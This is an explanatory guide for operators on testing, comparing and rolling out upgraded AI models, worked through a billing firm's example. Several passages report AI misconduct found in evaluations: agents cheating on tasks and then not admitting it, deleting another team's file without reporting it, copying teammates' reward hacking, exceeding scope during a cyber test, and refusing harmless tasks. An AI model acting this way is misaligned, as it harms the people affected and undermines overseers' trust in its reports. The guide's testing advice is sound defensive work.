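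The background instructions and memory also had uneven effects, raising Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but making no clear difference to the other two models. An operator therefore can't assume that instructions refined on one model will work on the next. These models came from different developers, so they may differ more than two versions of one model do. Even so, the billing firm should give the new model a test case in which a manager demands a forbidden refund, and see whether it calls the refund function. The firm will learn little by asking the model whether it will respect the refund policy.

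Memory can suffer in an upgrade because the new model inherits notes that the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, summarise 48 artificial work histories and then answer questions from each other's notes:

| Model answering | With its own notes | With the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% correct | 47.5% correct |
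| Qwen | 47.2% correct | 33.9% correct |

When an operator moves from Llama to Qwen, accuracy rises from 37.6% to 47.2% if Qwen writes its own notes. If Qwen inherits Llama's notes, accuracy instead falls to 33.9%, and the operator could easily blame the new model. Most of the loss arose when the models wrote the notes, because they left out facts that no reader could recover.

When the models instead stored facts as records in a fixed format, accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point or less after a swap. Goyal and Ray designed that format around the events in the histories, so it suited the artificial task unusually well. Their results on repair are probably more widely useful. Rewriting the old notes without the original history never restored accuracy to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but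 Llama never did because it ran out of room before finishing. The billing firm should therefore test the new model with the memory it will inherit, and keep the original history if its privacy rules allow.

Output formats are easier to check. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, all since superseded, and ran each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, but tasks that asked for JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, two models changed the type of error their code raised, and one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. The researchers used few prompts and ran them by hand, so the study cannot show how common such changes are. But any of them could stop an invoice program from working,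 and an automatic format check would catch most of them with almost no effort.

### Setting up the comparison

The first step is to collect real tasks while the old model can still be run for comparison. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that developers made about four-fifths of their genuine switches only after the retired model had stopped responding.

The tasks should come from the firm's own history and include past faults, complaints and awkward requests. The firm needs more than the original request to repeat a task. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a way to turn recorded agent runs into repeatable tests, points out that an agent's tools read outside data that may have changed since the original run. For the $500 invoice, the firm needs a copy of the code and the customer's records as they were when she complained, and the correct result,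 $250. Both models should start from identical copies.

Next, the firm should weight the tasks by what a failure would cost, which it has already estimated at $200 for an uncaught error in a draft repair and $20,000 for one in the live database. Tasks with expensive failures are often rare, so a random sample might contain too few to test. The firm can include more of them than their natural share and report their results separately. It can then adjust the overall figures to match its normal mix of work.

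Both models should run every task several times, over the same days and in mixed order. If the firm tests the old model in May and the new one in July, the supplier may have changed something else in between. Kang and colleagues also ran each model twice under identical conditions to measure how much its results varied. The billing firm can do the same with its old model. If the old model's results flip on 4% of tasks between two such runs, a 6% flip rate after the upgrade is much less alarming.

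Scoring has to cover what an agent did as well as what it said. For example, in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (2026), Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations for AI, compared GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 office workflows such as travel cancellations and payroll corrections. Each model ran every workflow five times and passed a run only if it left the database in exactly the right state. The GPT-5.6 models scored between 3.7 and 8.7 points lower than GPT-5.5 at matching settings, although Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of agents.

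In one case, a customer was owed a $662 refund because a $35 fee was not refundable. The newer model calculated and stated the right amount, but then refunded $697. A grader who read only the reasoning would have marked it correct. Toloka also examined every workflow whose results changed sharply between the models. It found 123 strong regressions, which went from at least four successes in five to at most one, and 30 strong fixes, which did the reverse. In about a third of the regressions the model did too much, for example by opening a duplicate case, and in about a quarter it wrote a wrong value.

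Toloka designed the benchmark itself. It also tested the two generations months apart, so it could not rule out hidden changes on OpenAI's side. Eleven other upgrades on the same workflows all improved the score, which suggests that an overall decline is unusual. But to find out whether its own upgrade was an exception, the firm would have to check the final state of its database, including for records that should not be there.

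Some results, such as the tone of a reply to a customer, have no exact answer, so the firm may want a model to grade them. It should use the same grading model throughout the comparison. If it upgraded the grader and the agent together, it could not tell which of them had caused a change in the grades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a regression rate of 22.6% when Qwen 3.0 replaced Qwen 2.5 as a judge of search results.

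People should also check a sample of the grades. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the software company Verint replaced a model in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. They calibrated the automatic scores against a limited number of human judgements and compared candidate models on correctness, refusals and style.

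The firm should write down its pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise a manager who already wants the new model can find reasons to dismiss its failures. Chishti and colleagues suggest separate marks for separate risks, such as a 95% pass rate for complex database code, 100% for output format and no security violations. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own tests by intuition. A firm can do better by basing its thresholds on the losses that failures would cause. Goyal and Ray set a good example by fixing four predictions and a five-point threshold before collecting their main results, then reporting that two of the predictions had failed.

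If the new model fails with the old prompt, the firm may reasonably adjust the prompt and try again. It should tune the prompt on one set of tasks and save another set for the final comparison, because a prompt tuned to the test tasks will look better than it is.

### The billing firm's decision

The billing firm runs each of its 500 tasks five times on both models and counts a task as right if at least four runs produce the correct result. The tasks are 450 code fixes and 50 changes to a copy of the live database. To pass on code fixes, the new model must do better overall by more than chance would explain, and programmers must find nothing unusually harmful among the negative flips. To pass on database changes, where one failure can do as much harm as a hundred bad drafts, it must not have more negative flips than positive ones.

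The usual way to check for chance is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 395 tasks that both models got right and the 35 that both got wrong, because those show no difference between them. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining 70 tasks would be as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b negative flips and c positive flips, the test statistic is

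(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here that is (25 − 45)² / 70 = 5.71. If the two models were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the overall improvement is probably real.

The result would be less certain if the firm ignored the pairing. Comparing 420 out of 500 with 440 out of 500 as though they came from separate sets of tasks gives a p-value of about 0.07. Using the same tasks for both models removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. The tasks still have to be independent, so ten versions of the same proration fault should not count as ten tasks.

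McNemar's test shows only whether one model succeeds more often. It treats a misspelt comment and a wrong refund as equal, and a significant result does not make the 25 negative flips acceptable. The firm therefore has to look at the two kinds of work separately:

| | Tasks | Negative flips | Positive flips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes | 450 | 21 | 44 | 0.004 |
| Live-database changes | 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.375 |
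| All tasks | 500 | 25 | 45 | 0.02 |

The new model is clearly better at code fixes. The programmers read all 21 negative flips, find mistakes that their ordinary review would catch, and approve the upgrade for this work.

Because the database tasks produced only five flips, the firm uses the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss odds directly. Five fair tosses split 4–1 or more unevenly 12 times in 32, so p = 0.375. Five flips are too few to show a difference at the 5% level, since even five negative flips and no positive ones would give p = 0.0625. The high p-value is therefore not evidence that the new model is safe for the database.

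The costs are also a reason not to upgrade immediately for this work. At the firm's earlier prices, turning a failure into a success is worth about $96 for a draft and $4,056 for a live change. On this set of tasks, the net gain of 23 code fixes would be worth about $2,200, and the net loss of three database changes would cost about $12,200. The $12,200 estimate is based on only five tasks and could easily be wrong, but it is large enough to justify more testing.

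If the true rates are 8% negative flips and 2% positive, the firm needs about 200 database tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. While it collects them, its programmers can examine the four failures. They might find that all four have the same cause, such as the model writing an extra record after the correct one, and that a changed instruction or a limit on the tool could prevent it. They would then need to test the repair on new tasks, because success on the four they had already studied would prove little. Until the new model passes, the firm uses it for code fixes and keeps the old one for the database.

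## Trusting a model that is more capable than whoever checks it

Suppose after the partial upgrade, the billing firm's orchestrator still runs on the old model while the subagent that repairs code runs on the new one. The weaker model then decides whether to accept the stronger model's work. The programmers are in much the same position when the new model explains a fault none of them had noticed.

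A checker can still learn a lot about a delegate that is more capable than itself. It can see whether a result passes a test written in advance, which files the delegate changed, and how often the delegate's past work turned out well. Work that has no such test is much harder to judge. If the delegate prefers one database design to another for a reason the checker can't follow, the checker has no way to tell whether the reason is sound.

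### Reasons for more trust and for more evidence

The obvious reason to trust a stronger model more is that it makes fewer mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 85.7% of single tries, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was right on 93.4%.

A stronger model should also be better at working out what people mean. If someone tells it to "fix the double charge", it is more likely to realise that the firm wants to correct every affected account. But when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, even though it solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved.

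One reason to ask more of a stronger model is that the mistakes it still makes may be harder to see. In an invented example, the old model gets 4% of repairs wrong and the programmers catch 80% of its mistakes, so 0.8% of repairs are faulty and get through. The new model gets only 2% wrong, but its mistakes are subtle and the programmers catch half of them. Now 1% of repairs are faulty and get through, even though the model makes half as many mistakes. An upgrade lets more faulty repairs through whenever the share of mistakes that the programmers miss grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate shrinks.

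The firm can estimate its new miss rate by asking the new model to write some deliberately faulty repairs, mixing them with genuine ones, and counting how many of the faulty ones the programmers miss. This estimate is rough, because faults that a model plants on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

A stronger model can also do more damage when it misbehaves. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that cheating could have worse consequences even if models don't cheat more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

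### Capability and conduct

Even when operators know how capable a model is, they still have to find out whether it cheats, whether it guesses when it doesn't know, and whether it does the same thing each time. Several organisations now measure these separately.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another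 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 short tasks that most people can do in about a minute, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models each tried every task six times. From the results, the researchers estimated a model's chance of being right on one try and on 16 tries in a row, four on each variant in a family.

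| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

The first two columns come from Kelly and colleagues and the last from Gray Swan's results. The same models rank best and worst on every measure, so capability and conduct are somewhat related, but the order of the models in between varies by measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent than Gemini 4 Hydrogen but cheated less than a quarter as often.

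An operator shouldn't rely much on small differences in cheating rates. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate may be close to Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it funds its public tests itself.

Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind over 16 tries. Part of the gap is due to Opus 5.5 refusing some harmless tasks, because Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. They also kept only tasks that at least one model had failed in an earlier trial, so the models would probably do better on simple tasks in general.

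GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, but it was the most inclined of four models to guess in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs the test. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that could not answer correctly gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In the results for October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

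A low rate doesn't make a model knowledgeable. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. An operator needs both figures and should compare models on the same version of the test, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed.

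An invented example shows how much guessing can cost. Suppose one model answers 80% of customers' billing questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest and refuses the others. A second model answers 70% correctly, guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest and refuses the others. The first gives a wrong answer to 11.8% of all questions and the second to 1.2%. If a right answer is worth $40 to the firm, a wrong one costs $200 and a refusal costs nothing, the first model earns $8.40 per question and the second $25.60. The first model, which is more accurate, is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs less than about $38.

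Most conduct tests examine one agent at a time, but agents may behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A low cheating rate in a solo test is therefore weak evidence that a subagent will behave well when it can read other agents' work.

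An operator also can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because it used another language model to search the records for cheating, and that model may have missed some.

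### What a system card can and cannot tell an operator

Much of the public evidence about a new model comes from its system card, the developer's published test report. Operators can learn from it what kinds of misbehaviour the developer has seen, which they would struggle to discover themselves, but not how often these will occur in their own harness, on their own tasks and with the permissions they grant.

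Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an incident that illustrates both points. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes this and three similar incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so someone who had read them would have known what to look for, but could not have worked out that the model would exceed its scope in about a fifth of these runs. That figure also doesn't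 apply to an ordinary operator, because the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models.

A system card is most useful as a source of test cases. After reading about those two faults, the billing firm could give the new model a repair that would be much easier with a payments password. The firm would leave a dummy password where the model can see it, forbid the model to use it, and record whether the model uses it anyway.

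Readers should also check who did the testing. The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a passage on the model's ability to do AI research that was drafted by an outside evaluator, METR (2026). Anthropic had the chance to edit the passage, and METR approved the final text. METR had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's assessment is better than no outside opinion, but it falls well short of an independent audit.

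### When a model is safe because it isn't capable enough

Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such tests to assess the overall risk that its models will act against people's interests in high-stakes settings. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

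The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. The review also concerns catastrophes, so an operator can't infer from it that a model will handle invoices properly.

If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause a disaster, that reason weakens with each more capable upgrade, and the developer has to argue for the model's safety again. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

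It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR could not use its existing tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need to develop harder ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

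The billing firm also relies on its model's limited capability, probably without having noticed. Suppose a programmer once left a working payments password in an old settings file. The old model never found it, so nothing went wrong. A more capable model might find the password while diagnosing a fault, and use it. The old model's 197 correct repairs couldn't have revealed this risk, because that model wasn't capable of making the mistake.

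Before each upgrade, the firm should therefore write down why it believes each serious failure won't happen. If the reason is that the harness blocks the action, it still applies after the upgrade as long as the more capable model can't get around the block. If the reason is that the old model behaved well in tests, the firm has to repeat the tests. If the reason is that the old model couldn't have done it, the firm should assume that the new one can and add a block, which in this case means deleting the password.

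### Tasks that a weaker checker can judge

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. The clearest case is a formal proof, which a mathematician or a model writes in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify every step. Kelly and colleagues mention a Lean version of a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among AI's recent achievements. Very few people could judge such a proof by reading it, but the program can check it without mathematical insight. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they care about.

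Few business results can be proved correct, but people can check many of them by recalculating. Suppose the new model rewrites the firm's billing code and none of the programmers fully understands it. A clerk who can't program can still work out by hand what a customer owes. If the clerk picks 299 invoices at random and finds them all correct, the firm can be 95% confident that the new code misprices fewer than 1% of invoices. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 invoices, again all correct.

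The clerk should choose the sample after the model has finished, and the model should have no access to it. Otherwise the model could write code that is right for those invoices and wrong for others. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare faults, such as a miscalculation that affects only customers who change plan on 29 February. The firm should therefore add some unusual cases to the sample.

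A weaker checker can also judge a model's proposal by trying it, without having to predict whether it will work, if the trial can be undone. The firm can send new wording for payment reminders to 200 customers, compare their payment times with those under the old wording, and switch back if the results are worse. This works only if any harm shows up before it is too late to reverse. A reminder that offends customers may do no visible damage until they decline to renew a year later.

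Cheating is harder to check for, because a capable agent may do it in a way that the checker doesn't recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and model-based judges can be unreliable at detecting it. The benchmark therefore builds shortcuts into its tasks in advance, so that a program can detect whether an agent takes one. The dummy payments password works the same way, since the firm needs only a log entry to see that an agent used it. This method misses any cheating that doesn't use a planted shortcut. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, and Anthropic's risk report lists as another limitation that its models may do this more than the company believes.

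### Tasks that a weaker checker cannot judge

Checking is hardest in open-ended research and design, where the work includes deciding what counts as success. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's staff know enough about AI research to notice. But if the billing firm asked a model to redesign its whole payment system, the firm might get a design that meets every goal the model set for itself and not discover until the following year that the goals were wrong.

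Experiments suggest that the kind of check makes a large difference. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. In one, the stronger model hid a backdoor in code and the weaker one had to find it. In another, two models debated a question and a weaker model judged. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 Elo points above the original overseer, a gap at which the stronger player should win about ten contests in eleven. Their estimates allowed for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one.

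Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a war game. The stronger models in these games were trying to win, whereas a subagent that repairs invoices is usually trying to help, so the results are better evidence about deliberate deception than about honest mistakes. They are still a reason not to rely on a much weaker model to find a backdoor by reading code.

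Repeating a task and comparing the answers is another check that needs little skill, but it becomes less useful as the delegate improves. Kelly and colleagues' averages imply that when GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, fails at least one of four tries at a task, it fails all four about 37% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is about 84%. Most of Astra's remaining failures are on tasks it gets wrong every time, so disagreement between runs will reveal few of them, although four wrong answers may still differ from one another.

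People also can't assume that a model will be right on tasks they find easy. In Kelly and colleagues' test, four people attempted the original version of each task. The models averaged 89% on tasks that all four people got right and 93% on tasks that one person got wrong. The models almost always got logical deduction right, though people found it hardest, and were much worse than people at counting objects in pictures. Human reviewers should therefore spend some time checking parts of the work that seem trivial, especially if the work involves images.

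### When the checker is wrong and the delegate is right

A checker that is weaker than the delegate will sometimes reject good work. Suppose a clerk at the billing firm writes a test question about the monthly bill for a customer who moved from the $200 plan to the $300 plan on the 16th of a 31-day month. The clerk assumes the month has 30 days and gives $250 as the expected answer. The new model correctly calculates $251.61 and is marked wrong. Even simple tasks can have faulty answer keys. After a quality check, Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 task families for faults that included ambiguous questions and inaccurate reference answers.

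Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade responses from newer models by comparing each response with a reference answer. A stronger model then audited the responses marked wrong and judged that only 3% might be correct. This suggests that a weaker model can grade stronger ones if it has the right answer to compare with. But the audit covered only rejected responses, so it didn't measure how often the grader accepted a wrong one.

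False alarms become a larger share of all rejections as the delegate improves, because the checker has fewer real faults to find. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad repairs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If the delegate gets 80% of repairs right, 20% of the checker's rejections are mistaken. If the delegate gets 98% right, 75% of its rejections are mistaken, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed.

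The firm should still treat a rejection by the checker as a reason to get more evidence, such as a recalculation by someone who has seen neither answer. In the second case, a rejected repair has a 25% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% for repairs in general. The firm should not let the delegate settle the dispute by arguing with the checker, because a more capable model may be more persuasive even when it is wrong.

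### What evidence to require

The evidence that the firm needs from a stronger model depends mainly on how far someone can check the result:

| How the firm can check the result | Example | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| An exact test covers all of it | A corrected invoice | The result passes the test; a person has confirmed that the test asks for the right thing; the agent cannot change the test |
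| A person can check a sample | New billing code | A random sample chosen after the work is finished, large enough for the error rate the firm can accept; some awkward cases |
| The firm can try it and undo it | New payment reminders | A small trial, with the measure of success and the end date fixed beforehand; a tested way back |
| Only judgement is available | A redesigned payment system | Separate tests of every part that allows one; a good record on similar work; conduct tests on this exact model version; review by people who did not see each other's opinions; a person's approval |
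| Nobody can check it in time, and the firm cannot undo it | Permanently deleting old payment records | No evidence is enough for the agent to act alone; it may recommend, and a person decides |

A model's conduct matters more for the tasks lower in the table. If an exact test covers the whole result and the agent can access only a copy of the code, the firm could accept a corrected invoice from a model that cheats in half its runs, and would lose little more than the cost of the failed attempts. For the redesigned payment system, the firm has to rely on the model's own account of why it chose one design over another, so a model that often guesses or hides its shortcuts is a poor choice for that work, however capable it is.

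## Switching models in stages and catching silent changes

The new model passed the billing firm's tests for code fixes, but those tests used old faults with known answers. They can't show how well the model will handle new faults, or how many of its mistakes the programmers will catch in an ordinary week. The firm can find out by handing over the work in steps while keeping the old version ready.

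### The steps

The firm should first fix the model version by naming one exact release in its settings. It should avoid aliases, which are names the supplier can point at a newer model. Google moved its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a different model in January 2026 and again in May. The firm should also record its instructions, tool definitions, harness release and settings, because a change to any of them can look like a change in the model.

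Next, the firm runs the new model in shadow. Both models receive each real task, but only the old model's work is used. The shadow run is the new model's first test on current work, including faults that nobody thought to put in the test set. It also shows what the new model costs and how long it takes, which OpenAI advises customers to compare before they switch. The new model has to work on copies of the code and data, or the firm could refund a customer twice. But a shadow run can't show the consequences of the new model's actions. If the new model asks a customer for more information, nobody answers, and its later fixes don't have to build on its earlier ones.

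Giving the new model a small share of real tasks fills that gap. Customers reply to it, programmers review its fixes under normal time pressure, and other software has to work with what it wrote. The firm should assign customers to the two models at random. If a programmer chose which model handled each fault, the new model might get the easy ones and look better than it is.

Giving the new model a larger share of the work exposes problems that depend on volume. A reviewer who carefully reads ten of its fixes a day may only skim them when there are a hundred. Increasing the share in stages also gives slow failures time to appear. A pricing mistake made on the 5th may do no harm until the firm sends invoices on the 1st of the next month, so the trial should include at least one invoice run before the new model gets all the work.

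At every step, the firm needs to be able to switch back to the old model. This means restoring the old instructions and settings along with the model name, and making sure the old model can handle any notes the new one has left in memory. A trial switch back on a quiet day will show whether this works and how long it takes. Switching back won't undo anything the new model has already done, so the firm should keep a list of the changes the new model makes.

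### How long a trial takes

Suppose the subagent makes 200 small fixes a day, most of them to individual customers' pricing rules, and the old model gets 2% of them wrong. (These figures are invented.) The firm gives each model half the fixes and wants to know whether the new one gets 4% wrong. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing if the failure rate really has doubled. The number of fixes that each model must make is

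n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% level and 80% power, and 0.03 is the average of the two failure rates. The answer is about 1,140. At 100 fixes a day for each model, the trial takes 11 to 12 days.

A more cautious firm would give the new model a smaller share. The same method, adjusted for unequal groups, gives these figures:

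| New model's share | Fixes it must make | Days | Extra failures if its rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 520 | 52 | 10 |
| 10% | 560 | 28 | 11 |
| 25% | 710 | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 1,140 | 11–12 | 23 |

Giving the new model a very small share of the work prevents fewer failures than it seems to. Raising the share from 10% to 25% halves the length of the trial and adds about three failures. Raising it from 25% to 50% shortens the trial by only a few more days.

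A shadow run can be quicker still, because both models do the same tasks. If 3% of tasks are negative flips (the old model succeeds and the new one fails) and 1% go the other way, about 780 tasks, or four days' work, are enough. But the programmers would have to judge two fixes for every task, preferably without knowing which model wrote which.

The firm should decide in advance when it will compare the failure rates. If it checks ten times during the trial and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Requiring a p-value of about 1% at each of the ten checks brings the chance back to 5%.

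Even a well-run trial can miss rare, costly failures. Suppose that once in 2,000 fixes, the new model makes a mistake that gets past review and costs the firm $20,000. There is a 57% chance that this never happens in 1,140 fixes, and a single case would hardly change the failure rate, so the trial will probably miss the problem. Yet these mistakes cost the firm an average of $10 per fix, about five times as much as the rise in failures from 2% to 4% that the trial can detect. That rise costs about $1.92 per fix, at the firm's earlier figure of $96 for each failed draft.

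To detect whether these failures had doubled, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the firm would need about 47,000 fixes from each model, which would take more than 15 months. That is too long to wait, so the firm has to rely on blocking the worst actions and testing rare cases deliberately. It should also switch back after a single severe failure, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

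### What suppliers allow

Operators can return to an old model only while the supplier still runs it. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants such as its Codex models, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Operators should check the actual dates as well as the policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

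Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60 days, from 23 November to 22 January. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service have to check those companies' dates instead.

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so an operator that misses the date will notice. Google Cloud's retired models also typically return an error, according to Google's *model versions*. But on the Gemini API, Google has been sending requests for retired models to newer ones. In October it began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after 3.7's general release.

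Google gave two weeks' notice that it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Programs that use Argon should keep working, so their operators may not notice the switch. But Carbon's hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test was nearly three times Argon's, so operators who chose Argon because it rarely guesses would be worse off.

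An exact model name therefore gives less protection on the Gemini API than elsewhere. Two weeks is also only half the time a trial at a 10% share would take. The billing firm should check a supplier's version policy before it builds on a model. If the API reports which model answered, the harness can log the name and raise an alarm when the name changes.

### Changes behind a fixed name

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before being detected. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and proposes a cheap test that needs only the model's answers.

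The test uses prompts for which two first tokens (words or parts of words) are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. It runs at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The model then gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but switches between the two for a tied prompt. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find tied prompts, the operator sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The operator sends them again later to check whether the pattern has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a model) and easily found tied prompts on most of them. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that used only a model's answers.

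Suppliers are now removing temperature, the setting that the test needs. Anthropic dropped it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of extra training from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. But only 23% of the endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, returned those probabilities.

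The billing firm can't use either method to learn whether its fixes have got worse, because many changes are harmless. To find out, it has to rerun a fixed set of its own tasks, perhaps once a week, and compare the results with earlier ones.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness:

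| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, to shorten long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour; because of a bug, this then happened on every turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tool | 10 April |
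| 16 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Scores fell 3% on one evaluation | 20 April |

The models' weights, the numbers that training produces, stayed the same throughout. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. But the changes reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, so they could affect an operator that had never opened Claude Code.

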